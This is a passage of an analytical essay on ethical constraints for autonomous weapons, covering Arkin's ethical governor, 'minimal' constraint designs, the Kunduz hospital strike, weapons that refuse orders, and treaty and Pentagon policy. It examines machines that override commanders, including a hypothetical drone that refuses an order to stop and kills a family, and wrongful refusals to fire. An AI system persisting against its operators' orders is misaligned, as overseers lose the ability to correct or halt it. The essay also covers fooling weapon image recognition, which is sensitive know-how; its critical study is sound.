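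This result depends entirely on the cemetery's classification as a landmark. No rule in the demonstration mentions funerals, although the result resembles respect for the dead or for mourners. If the same soldiers were burying a comrade in an open field inside the kill zone, this prohibition would not apply, and the governor would attack if it had an obligation to engage groups of soldiers and the expected harm was low enough.

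In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is inside the second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an active obligation states that "enemy convoys must be engaged", so the governor begins searching for a release point. It rejects one from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital and keeps searching until it finds one that would leave both buildings intact. It then allows the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

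The prototype's own weapon figures suggest a less harmful option. Against a small convoy, it gives the GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of success and a civilian-casualty radius of 2,000 feet, and it gives a Hellfire missile a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the shots were independent, four Hellfires would stop the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and they might well spare the taxi. The search did not have to evaluate this option because the bomb was already within the limit. Choosing the bomb could still be right, since a convoy that gets through may go on to kill people, but Walzer's principle at least requires someone to consider the alternative.

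The two scenarios also treat protected places differently. The rule on cultural property forbids attacking an enemy who is near a landmark, such as a cemetery, whereas the rule on hospitals forbids only attacking or damaging the hospital and does not protect an enemy beside it. The designers' wording created this difference, which the law of war does not require, and a small change to the wording of either rule could have reversed its result.

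The demonstrations show that the software applies its rules as its designers intended. They are much weaker evidence that a real weapon would obey the law. The simulation gives the software accurate target identification, which Arkin and his students acknowledge is a major assumption, and the weapon figures are hypothetical. Neither scenario includes any of the difficult cases from the previous section, such as a farmer with a rifle or a man with his hands up at dusk. Arkin calls the work "very preliminary", and his list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from noncombatants and translating the law into a form a machine can use.

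### Lawful attacks that never happen

Taken together, the governor's rules permit an attack only if

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and expected harm ≤ the limit for the target.

Under this design, the weapon attacks a lawful target only if it has an obligation to do so; permission alone is not enough. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the obligation as "human-generated", so the governor has no duty to fire unless a person has written one into its rules.

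Suppose the drone has correctly identified four enemy fighters in the truck on the road to the village. The only obligation in its database concerns convoys, and the prototype defines a small convoy as two to four vehicles. A single truck is not a convoy, so the governor holds fire and 20 villagers die. This is a missed engagement, even though the sensors worked and an attack would have been lawful. A second obligation to "engage fighters on their way to attack civilians" would have saved the villagers, but the drone would then need evidence about where the fighters were going and why.

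The design is equally rigid when an obligation does apply. If no prohibition applies and the harm is within the limit, the attack always goes ahead. A soldier might let a truck pass because the men in it look exhausted and are heading home. The governor can do that only if someone has written a rule for the situation in advance, or if an operator overrides the decision to attack.

The governor therefore guards against false engagements in two ways, because it withholds fire if a prohibition applies or if no obligation does. This also makes missed engagements more likely, unless the list of obligations is long and well chosen. Whether anyone has a duty to fire is a separate moral question, which the software leaves to the people who write that list.

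### Minimal constraints

Galliott and Scholz, two Australian researchers, call the fuller approach "MaxAI", for maximally just autonomy, and regard Arkin's governor as its most advanced prototype. Their own "minimally just" design includes no obligations and does not weigh harms. It receives its target from outside, through the normal military process, and its only function is to suppress the attack. Engineers could therefore also put it in a weapon that is not autonomous, such as an ordinary guided missile whose target a person has chosen.

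The constraints are hard-coded, so the weapon has to interpret much less. It avoids attacking anything marked with a protected symbol such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and people who show signs that they have surrendered or are otherwise hors de combat. Galliott and Scholz concede that some of these are harder to detect than others. A red cross on a white roof is a fairly simple pattern, but recognising surrender involves all the problems Sparrow describes.

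The weapon aborts only when it finds a protected object or behaviour that the people who planned the attack did not expect. If they already knew about it and took it into account, their decision stands. When the weapon aborts, it logs the event so that investigators can review it.

The truck example shows how much the two designs differ. In each case below, the commander has ordered a strike, the sensors identify everything correctly, and no one else is near the truck.

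| Who is in the truck | Ethical governor | Minimal constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Four fighters, with an obligation to attack them | Attacks | Allows the attack |
| Four fighters, with no obligation to attack them | Holds fire | Allows the attack |
| A family in an unmarked truck | Holds fire | Allows the attack |
| Four fighters with their hands up | Holds fire | Calls off the attack |
| Four fighters under a false red cross that nobody expected | Holds fire | Calls off the attack |

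The family is the most troubling case for MinAI. Nearly all civilians lack a protective emblem, and civilian status alone isn't on the list. If the commander mistakes the family for fighters, a MinAI weapon will kill them unless they make a gesture of surrender. This is a serious gap, though Galliott and Scholz do not present the design as a substitute for careful targeting by people. The governor protects the family only if its perception system can tell civilians from fighters, which is much harder than recognizing an emblem or a gesture of surrender.

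On the other hand, MinAI causes few missed engagements. It interferes with a lawful attack only when it finds a protected sign or mistakes something else for one.

### The case against the fuller design

Galliott and Scholz argue that a system that reasons about everything the law permits, including proportionality (MaxAI), can go wrong in more ways. It may have to resolve conflicts between different interests, and a mistake there could kill people. A system that only calls off attacks (MinAI) cannot add a wrongful attack of its own, though it may still be to blame for deaths that follow from its restraint. They conclude that MinAI is morally required, while MaxAI is at best optional.

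Galliott and Scholz also have practical objections. An armed drone may have to work without a radio link, and a small, disposable one may be unable to carry the computing power that complex moral reasoning needs. Operators who rely on such a system may lose the ability to make difficult judgements themselves, which would be dangerous if the system failed. Like Schieman, they worry that nobody can easily trace how a neural network reaches its output.

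Some of these points reflect the technology of 2018, and the last is less damaging to the governor than it seems. The governor's prototype applies explicit logical rules and can report exactly which one blocked an attack. Its perception system might well use neural networks, but so would a MinAI weapon that searches camera images for a red cross. The MinAI weapon's perception task is still narrower, because it searches for a few standard signs, while the governor must determine the status of every person in view.

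Another objection is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay sympathetic to Arkin, accepts this as a limit on where his design can work. It proposes adding machine learning, so that a weapon acquires habits of moral response roughly as a child does. According to the essay, Arkin rejects the idea because such a system could not reconstruct the reasons for its choices and its operator could not reliably predict what it would do. Galliott and Scholz avoid the problem by covering far fewer situations, and accept that their weapon will do nothing in the rest.

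### False emblems and fooled cameras

If weapons turn away from the red cross, fighters may start painting it on their trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law already forbids, and that armies can compare suspicious emblems with the Red Cross's information about its sites. If planners establish that an emblem is false, they can treat it as expected, and the weapon will ignore the emblem.

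This is a reasonable answer for a building that has been under observation for weeks, but it helps less with the truck. If the four fighters unroll a red cross after the radio link has failed, nobody can check it or mark it as expected. The drone will turn away, and the village will suffer for the deception. The exception for expected objects also creates the opposite risk, since planners who mistake a real emblem for a fake will have disabled its protection.

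An enemy might also interfere with the weapon's image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks that resembled ordinary wear caused a network to misread road signs. Someone could perhaps hide a red cross from a weapon in the same way. The experiment used cropped pictures of the signs, and Galliott and Scholz point out that when other researchers repeated it with a system that first had to find the sign in the whole scene, the system made no errors. They recognise that this does not settle the matter and recommend sharing code and images openly so that researchers can keep testing the systems under realistic conditions.

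Their response to direct attacks on the weapon is weaker. They argue that a target that damages the weapon's sensors in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the protection was unnecessary. But an ambulance may be parked next to the gun that damages the sensors, and the weapon could not then recognise the ambulance.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired on a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. According to Doctors Without Borders (2016), the medical charity that ran the hospital, the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. The gunship had a human crew and was not an autonomous weapon, but the official investigation traced the causes in unusual detail, enough to ask which encoded rules would have stopped the attack.

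U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes a series of errors. The crew was supporting Afghan troops who planned to clear a different compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early, so the crew lacked the usual mission information, and one of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way. After avoiding a threat from the ground, the aircraft took up a position from which it could not locate targets precisely. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intended compound, the sensors pointed to the middle of a field. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital.

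After 15 seconds, an air controller with the ground force, who could not see the compound, passed on confirmation that it was the right one. When the crew reported nine men there, he replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the men were hostile. Later, from directly overhead, the crew entered the coordinates again and saw the correct compound. They asked for a description, but the answer was vague and roughly matched the hospital, so they went back to treating the hospital as the target. They watched it for 68 minutes in total, then fired 211 rounds over half an hour.

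Arkin warns about this type of error, which he calls "scenario fulfillment". People under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. He cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and argues that robots need not have this weakness.

The hospital's staff had given its coordinates to several American commands, and it had been on the US military's no-strike list, a database of protected sites, since October 2014. The *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, from CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, reports that the crew did not have ready access to the list during the strike and that the hospital had no red cross or similar emblem that the crew could readily see at night.

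*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that a drone with Arkin's rules "simply would not have fired at the hospital" unless a person overrode it. The essay's two reasons are that the drone would have the coordinates of protected places in its memory and that it would refuse to attack anything with a red cross on it. Given the official findings, the second reason fails, and the part of MinAI that looks for protective symbols would probably have made no difference either.

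The stored coordinates are a much better reason, and they support both designs. The governor would treat an attack on the hospital as prohibited. A MinAI system would count the hospital as an unexpected protected site, since nobody in the crew or the ground force realised what it was. Either system could compare the target's coordinates with the list without a working radio link, as long as the list was already on board. The crew left early, without the list, and a machine that depended on a mission file that technicians load shortly before take-off might also have left without it.

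The comparison also requires an accurate position. While the sensors were imprecise, software might have placed the hospital a few hundred metres from its real location and found no match on the list. A wide buffer around each protected site would make such a miss less likely, but the intended target was only about 400 metres from the hospital, so a wide enough buffer could have blocked an attack there too. The check would have been more reliable once the aircraft was directly overhead.

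Two of the governor's other rules might have prevented the strike. One forbids attacks outside the mission's kill zones, and it would have stopped this one if planners had drawn a zone tightly around the intended compound rather than around the whole neighbourhood. The other allows the governor to fire only when an obligation requires it. The investigation found that the ground commander's request amounted to an offensive strike that he had no authority to order, even though the controller told the crew that the rules on self-defence covered it. The crew had seen no hostile acts. If the only obligation in the governor's database had been to defend friendly troops from an attack in progress, the governor would have held fire.

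But that result depends on which evidence the software accepts. Arkin's design can use outside intelligence as well as data from the robot's own sensors. If the governor had accepted the controller's statement that the nine men were hostile, it could have reached the same wrong conclusion as the crew, perhaps much faster.

An automatic comparison of the aim point with an up-to-date list is therefore the simplest measure and the one most likely to have saved the hospital. It requires very little artificial intelligence, and it supports Galliott and Scholz's view that a few basic checks would prevent some disasters. After the strike, the US military announced a similar measure (CENTCOM, 2016): aircraft systems now carry the no-strike list from the start, so crews depend less on communications after take-off. The announcement describes no mechanism that would stop a crew from firing.

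A list works only if its entries are accurate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites reports of an internal American investigation into the strike of 28 February 2026, which killed at least 165 schoolgirls. The investigation suggests that the school was identified as a military base because of outdated data. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise traces the strike to faulty intelligence, which AI then rapidly fed into operations. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* considers it unclear how far AI contributed. In any case, checking the target against the same outdated data would not have made a weapon hold fire.

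### From prototype to weapon

Arkin's project ended with a proof of concept. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such work and get "little or no feedback", and he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it. MinAI seems to have had a similar history. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt still treat MinAI as a framework for designing future weapons. They recommend, among other safeguards, a hard-coded ability to end any action against a protected symbol.

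None of these accounts describes a fielded weapon with either design, or a test of one outside a simulation. There are therefore no public figures on how often either design would prevent a false engagement or cause a missed one. Such a weapon may still exist in 2026, since armies keep much of their software secret and may have built similar checks under another name.

The United States does not appear to require even the simplest of these checks. According to a Just Security article, the Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and its tests do not cover protective emblems. The article recommends a pass-or-fail test that an algorithm would fail if it proposed a strike when an emblem was present.

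Such a test would be more useful if machines could detect the emblems more easily. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes one that works across several frequencies, so that a weapon could detect it even where a painted cross is hard to see. The signal would include encryption and authentication to make it harder to fake. If it worked, it would address the invisible emblem at Kunduz and, in part, the false red cross on the truck, but it would not make a family without a transmitter any safer.

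## What it means for a weapon to refuse an order

Both the ethical governor and MinAI can stop an attack that a commander has ordered. Holland Michel (2026), in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, calls this refusal. By his definition, a computer system refuses when it autonomously rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay in line with a higher goal. A chatbot refuses if it withholds the recipe for mustard gas from a user who asks for it. The drone refuses if its commander orders it to destroy the truck and a built-in rule blocks the attack because the passengers have their hands up. The word implies only that a rule in the machine's software outranks the order, not that the machine has a will of its own.

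Many people would welcome a weapon that could refuse an order. Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel infers that, on that view, weapons that could refuse would seem less problematic.

### Holding fire without refusing

A drone that holds fire has refused an order only if a higher rule blocked the shot. If the commander orders the strike and a corroded contact keeps the missile on its rail, the drone has malfunctioned. A refusal can also result from an error. If the software mistakes the driver's wave for a gesture of surrender, and the rule on surrender blocks the shot, the drone has refused, but wrongly. A technician can fix the malfunction by replacing the contact, but correcting the wrongful refusal requires better perception or a different rule.

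A drone may also be unable to carry out an order, because dust hides the truck or because it runs out of fuel before it arrives. A less obvious case is a drone that has found a truck but whose certainty falls short of the threshold. This is a refusal, because the drone could still fire and holds back only because a rule gives doubt priority over the order. Holland Michel's wording blurs the line between inability and refusal a little, since he describes an order that "cannot be executed" because many civilians are near the target, even though their presence wouldn't prevent the missile from working.

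He also suggests that people who call for failsafes and self-destruct features have endorsed refusal, perhaps without realising it. This seems too broad. Suppose a timer destroys the drone 30 minutes after launch, and the truck comes into view a minute later. The timer would have gone off whatever the order was and whoever was in the truck. If the commander knew about it, his order amounted to "attack within 30 minutes", and the drone didn't disobey it. But a drone that destroys itself because its camera has found a school beside the truck does refuse, since the explosion depends on checking the order against a higher rule.

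A soldier's conscientious objection is a more personal kind of refusal. According to E-International Relations, American applicants must show a "firm, fixed and sincere objection" to war in any form, based on religious training and belief, and cannot object only to a particular war. A drone operator who became a pacifist would put down her controls as the truck approached, whether its passengers were fighters or a family. The drone's constraint blocks only some attacks. Other people wrote it, and the drone gives up nothing by following it. The drone is more like a soldier who would obey most orders to fire but disobeys this one because it is unlawful.

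### When soldiers must disobey

Under customary law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Soldiers who obey one are criminally responsible if they knew it was unlawful, or should have known because it was so plainly unlawful. They also have a duty to obey lawful orders and may go to prison if they don't. Soldiers can meet both duties without legal training because an order is "manifestly" unlawful only if a person of ordinary understanding would recognise at once that it was criminal.

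States differ on how much further a soldier's judgement should go. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast a narrow American rule with a wider German one. American soldiers have to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones and obey the lawful ones. Obedience is a defence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

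According to Grimal and Pollard, German doctrine tells soldiers not to carry out an order if it violates their own or a third party's human dignity, is of no use for service, or is one that nobody could reasonably expect them to carry out. They attribute the breadth of these exceptions to Germany's history of unconditional obedience. From 1934, its soldiers swore a personal oath to Hitler.

The Iraq war tested both approaches. In 2006, First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy because he believed the war was unlawful. The American courts would not consider that argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the same war. In 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, citing his freedom of conscience. Both men objected to the war itself, so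 their cases show more about how each country views obedience than about what a soldier should do when ordered to fire on a truck.

If the four passengers have surrendered, an order to shoot them is plainly unlawful under either rule. The rules lead to different results if the four are fighters, and so lawful targets, but the commander wants them dead only because one of them killed his brother. An American soldier would have to obey, but a German soldier could argue that the order is of no use for service because its purpose is private revenge.

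The German rule is also harder to put into software. The court allowed the major to refuse but did not rule that he had to, and a person can have that freedom without using it. A program needs a condition that determines when it refuses, so an engineer encoding the German rule must either make refusal a requirement or leave the freedom out.

Orders can be unclear as well as unlawful. Australian doctrine tells soldiers to ask for clarification of an ambiguous order and, if they cannot get it, to stay within the law of war. A drone out of radio contact cannot ask for clarification, so it can only stay within the law of war.

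### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard want machines to check orders more thoroughly than soldiers can. Their "embodied artificial intelligence" can refuse an order to use force but cannot choose to use force on its own. It might be a missile, an unarmed reconnaissance drone or software at headquarters. They expect such machines to count, at first sight, as "conscious", but checking orders does not appear to require consciousness.

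They consider the narrow rule too weak for this purpose, because it lets through any order that is not plainly unlawful. The wide one relies on human dignity, which they think nobody can quantify. Their own "robot rules of engagement" divide the work among separate systems, each with a single task:

1. The first system authenticates the order.
2. The second has three parts, which check whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. These checks run in a continuous loop.
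3. The third compares the order with the wider body of law and the state's own military rules. It also looks for signs that the person who gave the order is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.
4. The last system either lets the order proceed, perhaps while the checks continue, or refuses it.

In a "passive" refusal, the weapon reports the problem to the person who gave the order and allows a similar order. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it also adds safeguards against similar orders.

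The loop matters because an order can become unlawful after the commander gives it. If a child climbs into the truck, the next round of checks should detect the change. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their system might also have prevented the American warship's attack on the Iranian airliner in 1988, because it could have detected the airliner's identification signal.

A state's military rules may add restrictions, but in this design they cannot loosen international law. In one scenario, a robot receives an order to obtain information "by any means necessary". Grimal and Pollard hold that the robot must refuse to torture anyone, even if the state has issued guidance with a more convenient definition of torture.

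The check for revenge is less convincing. Grimal and Pollard write that the machine should reject an order that complies with the law of war if there is evidence of human error, and they count revenge among the human flaws it should look for. The evidence could be indirect, such as a lawful order that conflicts with the rules of engagement on certain targets. Suppose the commander whose brother died orders a strike on the four fighters while they are on their way to kill the 20 villagers. The order is lawful and serves an obvious military purpose, but if the drone refuses it because of his motive, the villagers die.

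An angry commander may be more likely to misidentify the truck, so his anger is a good reason to check the facts again. If every check still supports the attack, it is hard to see why his motive should stop it.

### A nuclear launch with communications down

The last of Grimal and Pollard's four scenarios applies these rules to a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers, A and B, are at war, and A's president authorises a nuclear attack. Strategic command forwards the order to a submarine commander and to a general who oversees at least two other launch sites. All communications then fail. The submarine carries a machine that examines the order before launch.

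The machine first authenticates the order, which on the American model would involve a code unique to the president. It then checks the target. A military installation could pass, but the machine should refuse if the evidence suggests that the target is the civilian population. For proportionality, Grimal and Pollard suggest that the order might pass if the strategic level has authorised the launch and all the expected civilian harm. This check is rather weak, because the machine would be relying on the judgement it is supposed to test.

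The check on precautions has more force. If the machine established before the radio failed that A had tried every other suitable way to defeat the enemy, it lets the launch continue. If it calculates that another weapon would achieve a similar result, it should prevent the launch, at least until it has more information. Finally, the machine compares the order with the state's rules on nuclear launch and looks for signs that someone has overwritten the order or given it maliciously.

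A machine following the narrow American rule would allow a lawful launch even if a conventional weapon would have been enough, while one following the wide German rule would block almost any launch. Grimal and Pollard intend their test to fall between the two.

The paper is less consistent about what should happen when the machine finds a problem. In the scenario, the machine refuses only passively, by urging caution and leaving the decision to people. But according to the conclusion, the machine "could, would, and should abort a nuclear launch" if there are any red flags. These are very different safeguards, since a commander determined to launch can ignore a warning.

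Passive refusal is even harder when communications are lost, because it is meant to inform the person who gave the order. The submarine cannot reach the president, but its commander is on board and can read the warning. The drone above the truck has no one to warn once jamming has cut its link, so it must either fire or hold fire.

A refusal on the submarine also does not stop the general's missiles. Grimal and Pollard therefore want the first check as high in the chain of command as possible. They even raise the possibility of building it into the briefcase that the president uses to authorise a launch.

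### Whether the law requires such machines

Grimal and Pollard argue that commanders will sometimes have a legal duty to use machines that can refuse. Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics. A commander who has a missile that can check for civilians just before it strikes, but uses a cruder one that kills more of them, would breach that duty. They add that a machine that can make such a check must also be able to refuse.

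Much depends on the word "feasible". The usual definition comes from a treaty on mines and booby traps: what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition allows soldiers to save scarce weapons. In one of Grimal and Pollard's examples, a soldier has two grenades, and only one of them can assess the risk to civilians before it detonates. He may save that one for the crowded district he is about to enter.

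National doctrines also differ on when forces must use precision weapons. Under Australian doctrine, a force that has precision-guided weapons does not always have to use them. American doctrine lets commanders consider the need to conserve resources. German doctrine is stricter and requires commanders to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Grimal and Pollard expect German and French forces to have less freedom than American ones to leave autonomous weapons unused.

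The argument also assumes that the machine reduces civilian harm, but no public field results exist for either design in the previous section. A high rate of wrongful refusals would also count against a weapon, because feasibility includes military considerations.

A weapon's ability to check its target does not always justify giving it the power to refuse an order. While the radio link works, checking and reporting are enough, because if the drone reports a child beside the truck, its operator can call off the strike. Once jamming cuts the link, finding the child is useless unless the drone can stop the missile itself. The argument for refusal is therefore strongest for weapons that are out of contact, whose refusals nobody can correct in time.

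### Whether refusal undermines compliance

Grimal and Pollard see robot refusal as a way to obey the law more reliably. Holland Michel doubts that the person who gives the order is obeying the law at all. His argument has four steps:

1. To comply with the law, a person must be able to follow it deliberately rather than break it.
2. A weapon that refuses unlawful orders prevents its user from breaking the law.
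3. The user therefore loses the ability to follow it deliberately.
4. So the user is neither complying with the law nor violating it, but doing "some third thing".

He adds that as refusal systems become more explicitly oriented towards the law, the problem gets worse and it becomes harder to meet the widely accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully.

Leebaw's *Justice and the faithless* gives the first step some support. She argues that the duty to disobey in international criminal law requires critical judgement and moral agency, which prominent explanations of why people comply with international law neglect. A soldier who has never had to judge an order may be poorly prepared to do so when no machine is there to block it.

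Still, not every rule requires this kind of agency. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, and a commander who never attacks any complies, whether out of principle or fear of prison. But Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who doesn't try to find out who is in the truck fails in this duty even if the drone refuses to fire. Grimal and Pollard briefly consider whether a machine that makes its own checks could lighten the commander's burden, and think it perhaps unlikely.

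The second step is also doubtful. Suppose the commander knows that the four passengers have surrendered and orders the drone to kill them anyway. The drone's refusal prevents the killing, but the commander still chose to give a plainly unlawful order, so "some third thing" is a strange description of what he did.

Suppose a more careful commander sees the raised hands and decides not to order the attack. The drone would have refused the order, but its constraint played no part in his decision. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. If Frankfurt was right, the careful commander follows the law deliberately, even though the drone would have prevented him from breaking it.

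Holland Michel's description better fits a third commander, who orders a strike on the truck and lets the drone determine whether anyone has surrendered. If the drone holds fire, he has chosen neither to spare the four nor to kill them.

A weapon's refusal is more like a speed limiter that keeps a truck to the legal limit than like a gun's safety catch. The catch may block a shot that the user is trying to fire, and nobody thinks it undermines the user's agency, but it blocks lawful and unlawful shots alike, and the user can release it. A driver who chooses to install a speed limiter is using it to comply with the speed limit. If his employer installed it against his wishes, he may deserve no credit for his speed, but he is still within the limit. Holland Michel seems to be right about credit, at least for some users, but their conduct is still either lawful or unlawful.

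A commander may choose a drone because it will not fire on people who surrender. He exercises his agency by making that choice, even though he gives up some control over what happens later.

Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would describe only a loss to the commander. The four people with their hands up have a right not to be shot, and that right does not depend on whether he has a chance to act well. Holland Michel accepts that a refusal may have the same consequences as deliberate compliance. It would be perverse to prefer a drone that kills the four on command over one that refuses, for the sake of the commander's agency.

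The objection would carry more weight if the loss of agency eventually harmed civilians too. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, describes how this might happen. Layers of computation, confidence scores and validation can act as a "moral car wash", so that leaders experience violence as authorised by the system rather than as their own. On the road to the village, a commander might describe the truck carelessly because he expects the drone to catch any mistake. Filler does not think ethical frameworks for machines are the answer, and attributes any gap in accountability to institutional choices.

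If a constraint blocks 90% of mistaken orders, carelessness would have to increase commanders' mistakes more than tenfold before more of them got through than without the constraint. If it blocks only half, mistakes would have to more than double. Nobody has measured how much more careless commanders become, which is a reason to monitor their orders as well as the attacks that follow.

A constraint against unlawful attacks does not preserve the freedom to spare a lawful target. Researchers at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI fear that law-abiding weapons could eliminate this freedom. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise suggests that such weapons could comply with the law's rules yet clash with its humanitarian ethos.

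### Refusing to fire and refusing to stop

An order to cease fire is an instruction too, so a weapon could refuse it under Holland Michel's definition. Suppose the drone is closing in on the truck when the radio link briefly returns. The commander has just learned that the passengers are a family, and he orders the drone to break off. But its software still classifies them as fighters and is programmed to put protecting the village above his orders, so the drone continues its attack and kills the family.

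The duty to disobey unlawful orders does not support letting a weapon refuse an order to hold fire. An order to fire may be manifestly unlawful, but an order to hold fire hardly ever is, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. The argument from precaution does not support such a refusal either. Article 57 requires a commander to cancel an attack once he learns that the target is civilian, and a drone that rejects the order to stop prevents him from doing so.

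Military law has treated this kind of disobedience severely. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, allowed a superior to kill on the spot any soldier who committed certain acts of violence and disobeyed the superior's order to stop.

In the truck example, 20 people die if the drone wrongly refuses to fire, and four die if it wrongly refuses to stop. These death tolls do not support Grimal and Pollard's observation that a malfunction does less damage in a machine that cannot authorise force. The difference between the two errors is in what people can still do about them. In most situations, though not in the truck example, a commander whose drone will not fire can send another one or warn the village. If the drone will not stop, he can do nothing for the family.

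An order to stop may also be based on information that the drone lacks, such as a relative's phone call about who is in the truck. The difference between refusing to fire and refusing to stop grows when many drones share a software fault. An army may lose a battle if its drones all wrongly refuse to fire, but drones that wrongly refuse to stop may go on killing civilians after everyone in command has recognised the mistake.

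Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's error by lowering the nose. But an anti-stall system takes over part of the flying, whereas a weapon that refuses to fire only withholds an action. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. The comparison therefore illustrates the danger of a machine that persists against its operator's wishes at least as well as the benefits of refusal. A weapon that can reject an order to stop does not meet the standard in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, which argues that designers should build military systems for human oversight and intervention.

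A drone can continue a strike after an order to stop without refusing the order. It may be unable to comply because a missile has passed the point at which anyone can call it off. The fighters in the truck might also send a fake order to stop. If the drone ignores that message because it cannot authenticate it, it has not refused an order, because the commander never gave one. But strict authentication could also make the drone ignore a genuine order to stop, if jamming garbles the order so badly that it fails the check. Designers could accept weaker proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack, but the enemy would then find it easier to call off a lawful strike.

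## Who sets the rules and who can override them

A constraint protects people only while it is in force. Suppose the drone above the truck has a rule against attacking people with their hands up. The manufacturer could have left the rule out, a technician could delete it before take-off, and an operator could override it in flight. People set and remove such rules at six levels.

| Level | Who decides | Who can set the rule aside | Who answers for it |
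|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The governments that join | A government, by staying out or withdrawing | The state, and individuals who commit war crimes |
| National directive | The defence ministry | The minister, by revising it | The minister, to the government and legislature |
| Legal review of a new weapon | The state's own lawyers | The same state, since no outside body checks | The state |
| Rules of engagement for a mission | Commanders, and engineers who turn the rules into code | A higher commander | The commanders and engineers |
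| Manufacturer's design | The company, within its contract | The military, if it can change the software | The company, mostly to its customer |
| Override | The operator | The operator, with a second person in Arkin's design | Both of them |

### Treaty talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a new rule. In September 2025, 42 states told the convention's expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text.

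A year later, the draft lost several safeguards. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, reports that the American and Russian delegations had a clause removed that required a person to verify any target identified by AI before a strike. They also had the words "predictably" and "reliably" and a provision on ethics taken out. According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which draws on the same report, the changes took about 15 hours on the last day of talks. The account comes from three people familiar with the closed sessions.

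On the road to the village, the verification clause would have required the drone to hold fire once jamming had cut the link, because nobody could have confirmed its choice of truck.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) describes a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

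The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It also pointed to a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could start talks there without every state's consent. But the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main users of these weapons might stay out.

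None of these proposals requires a weapon to be able to refuse an order. The ICRC's prohibitions would keep some weapons out of use altogether, and commanders could apply many of its restrictions through their own orders. The 42 states asked for negotiations, and the November mandate leaves the content of the instrument open.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense sets its own policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. It first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last publicly updated it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force.

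"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The standard doesn't require constant control, so a commander who studied the road, the traffic and the drone's error rates before launch might well meet it, even if nobody could reach the drone afterwards.

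In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to a hasty revision, Senator Ruben Gallego describes the directive's procedures as ensuring that weapons operate within geographic limits and allow for termination (Gallego 2026). The 2023 text also requires designers to make a weapon end an attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its commander intended. This comes closest to requiring a weapon to refuse, but the commander sets the limits. If he wanted to kill four people who had surrendered, and they were inside the area he had set, this requirement would not stop the drone.

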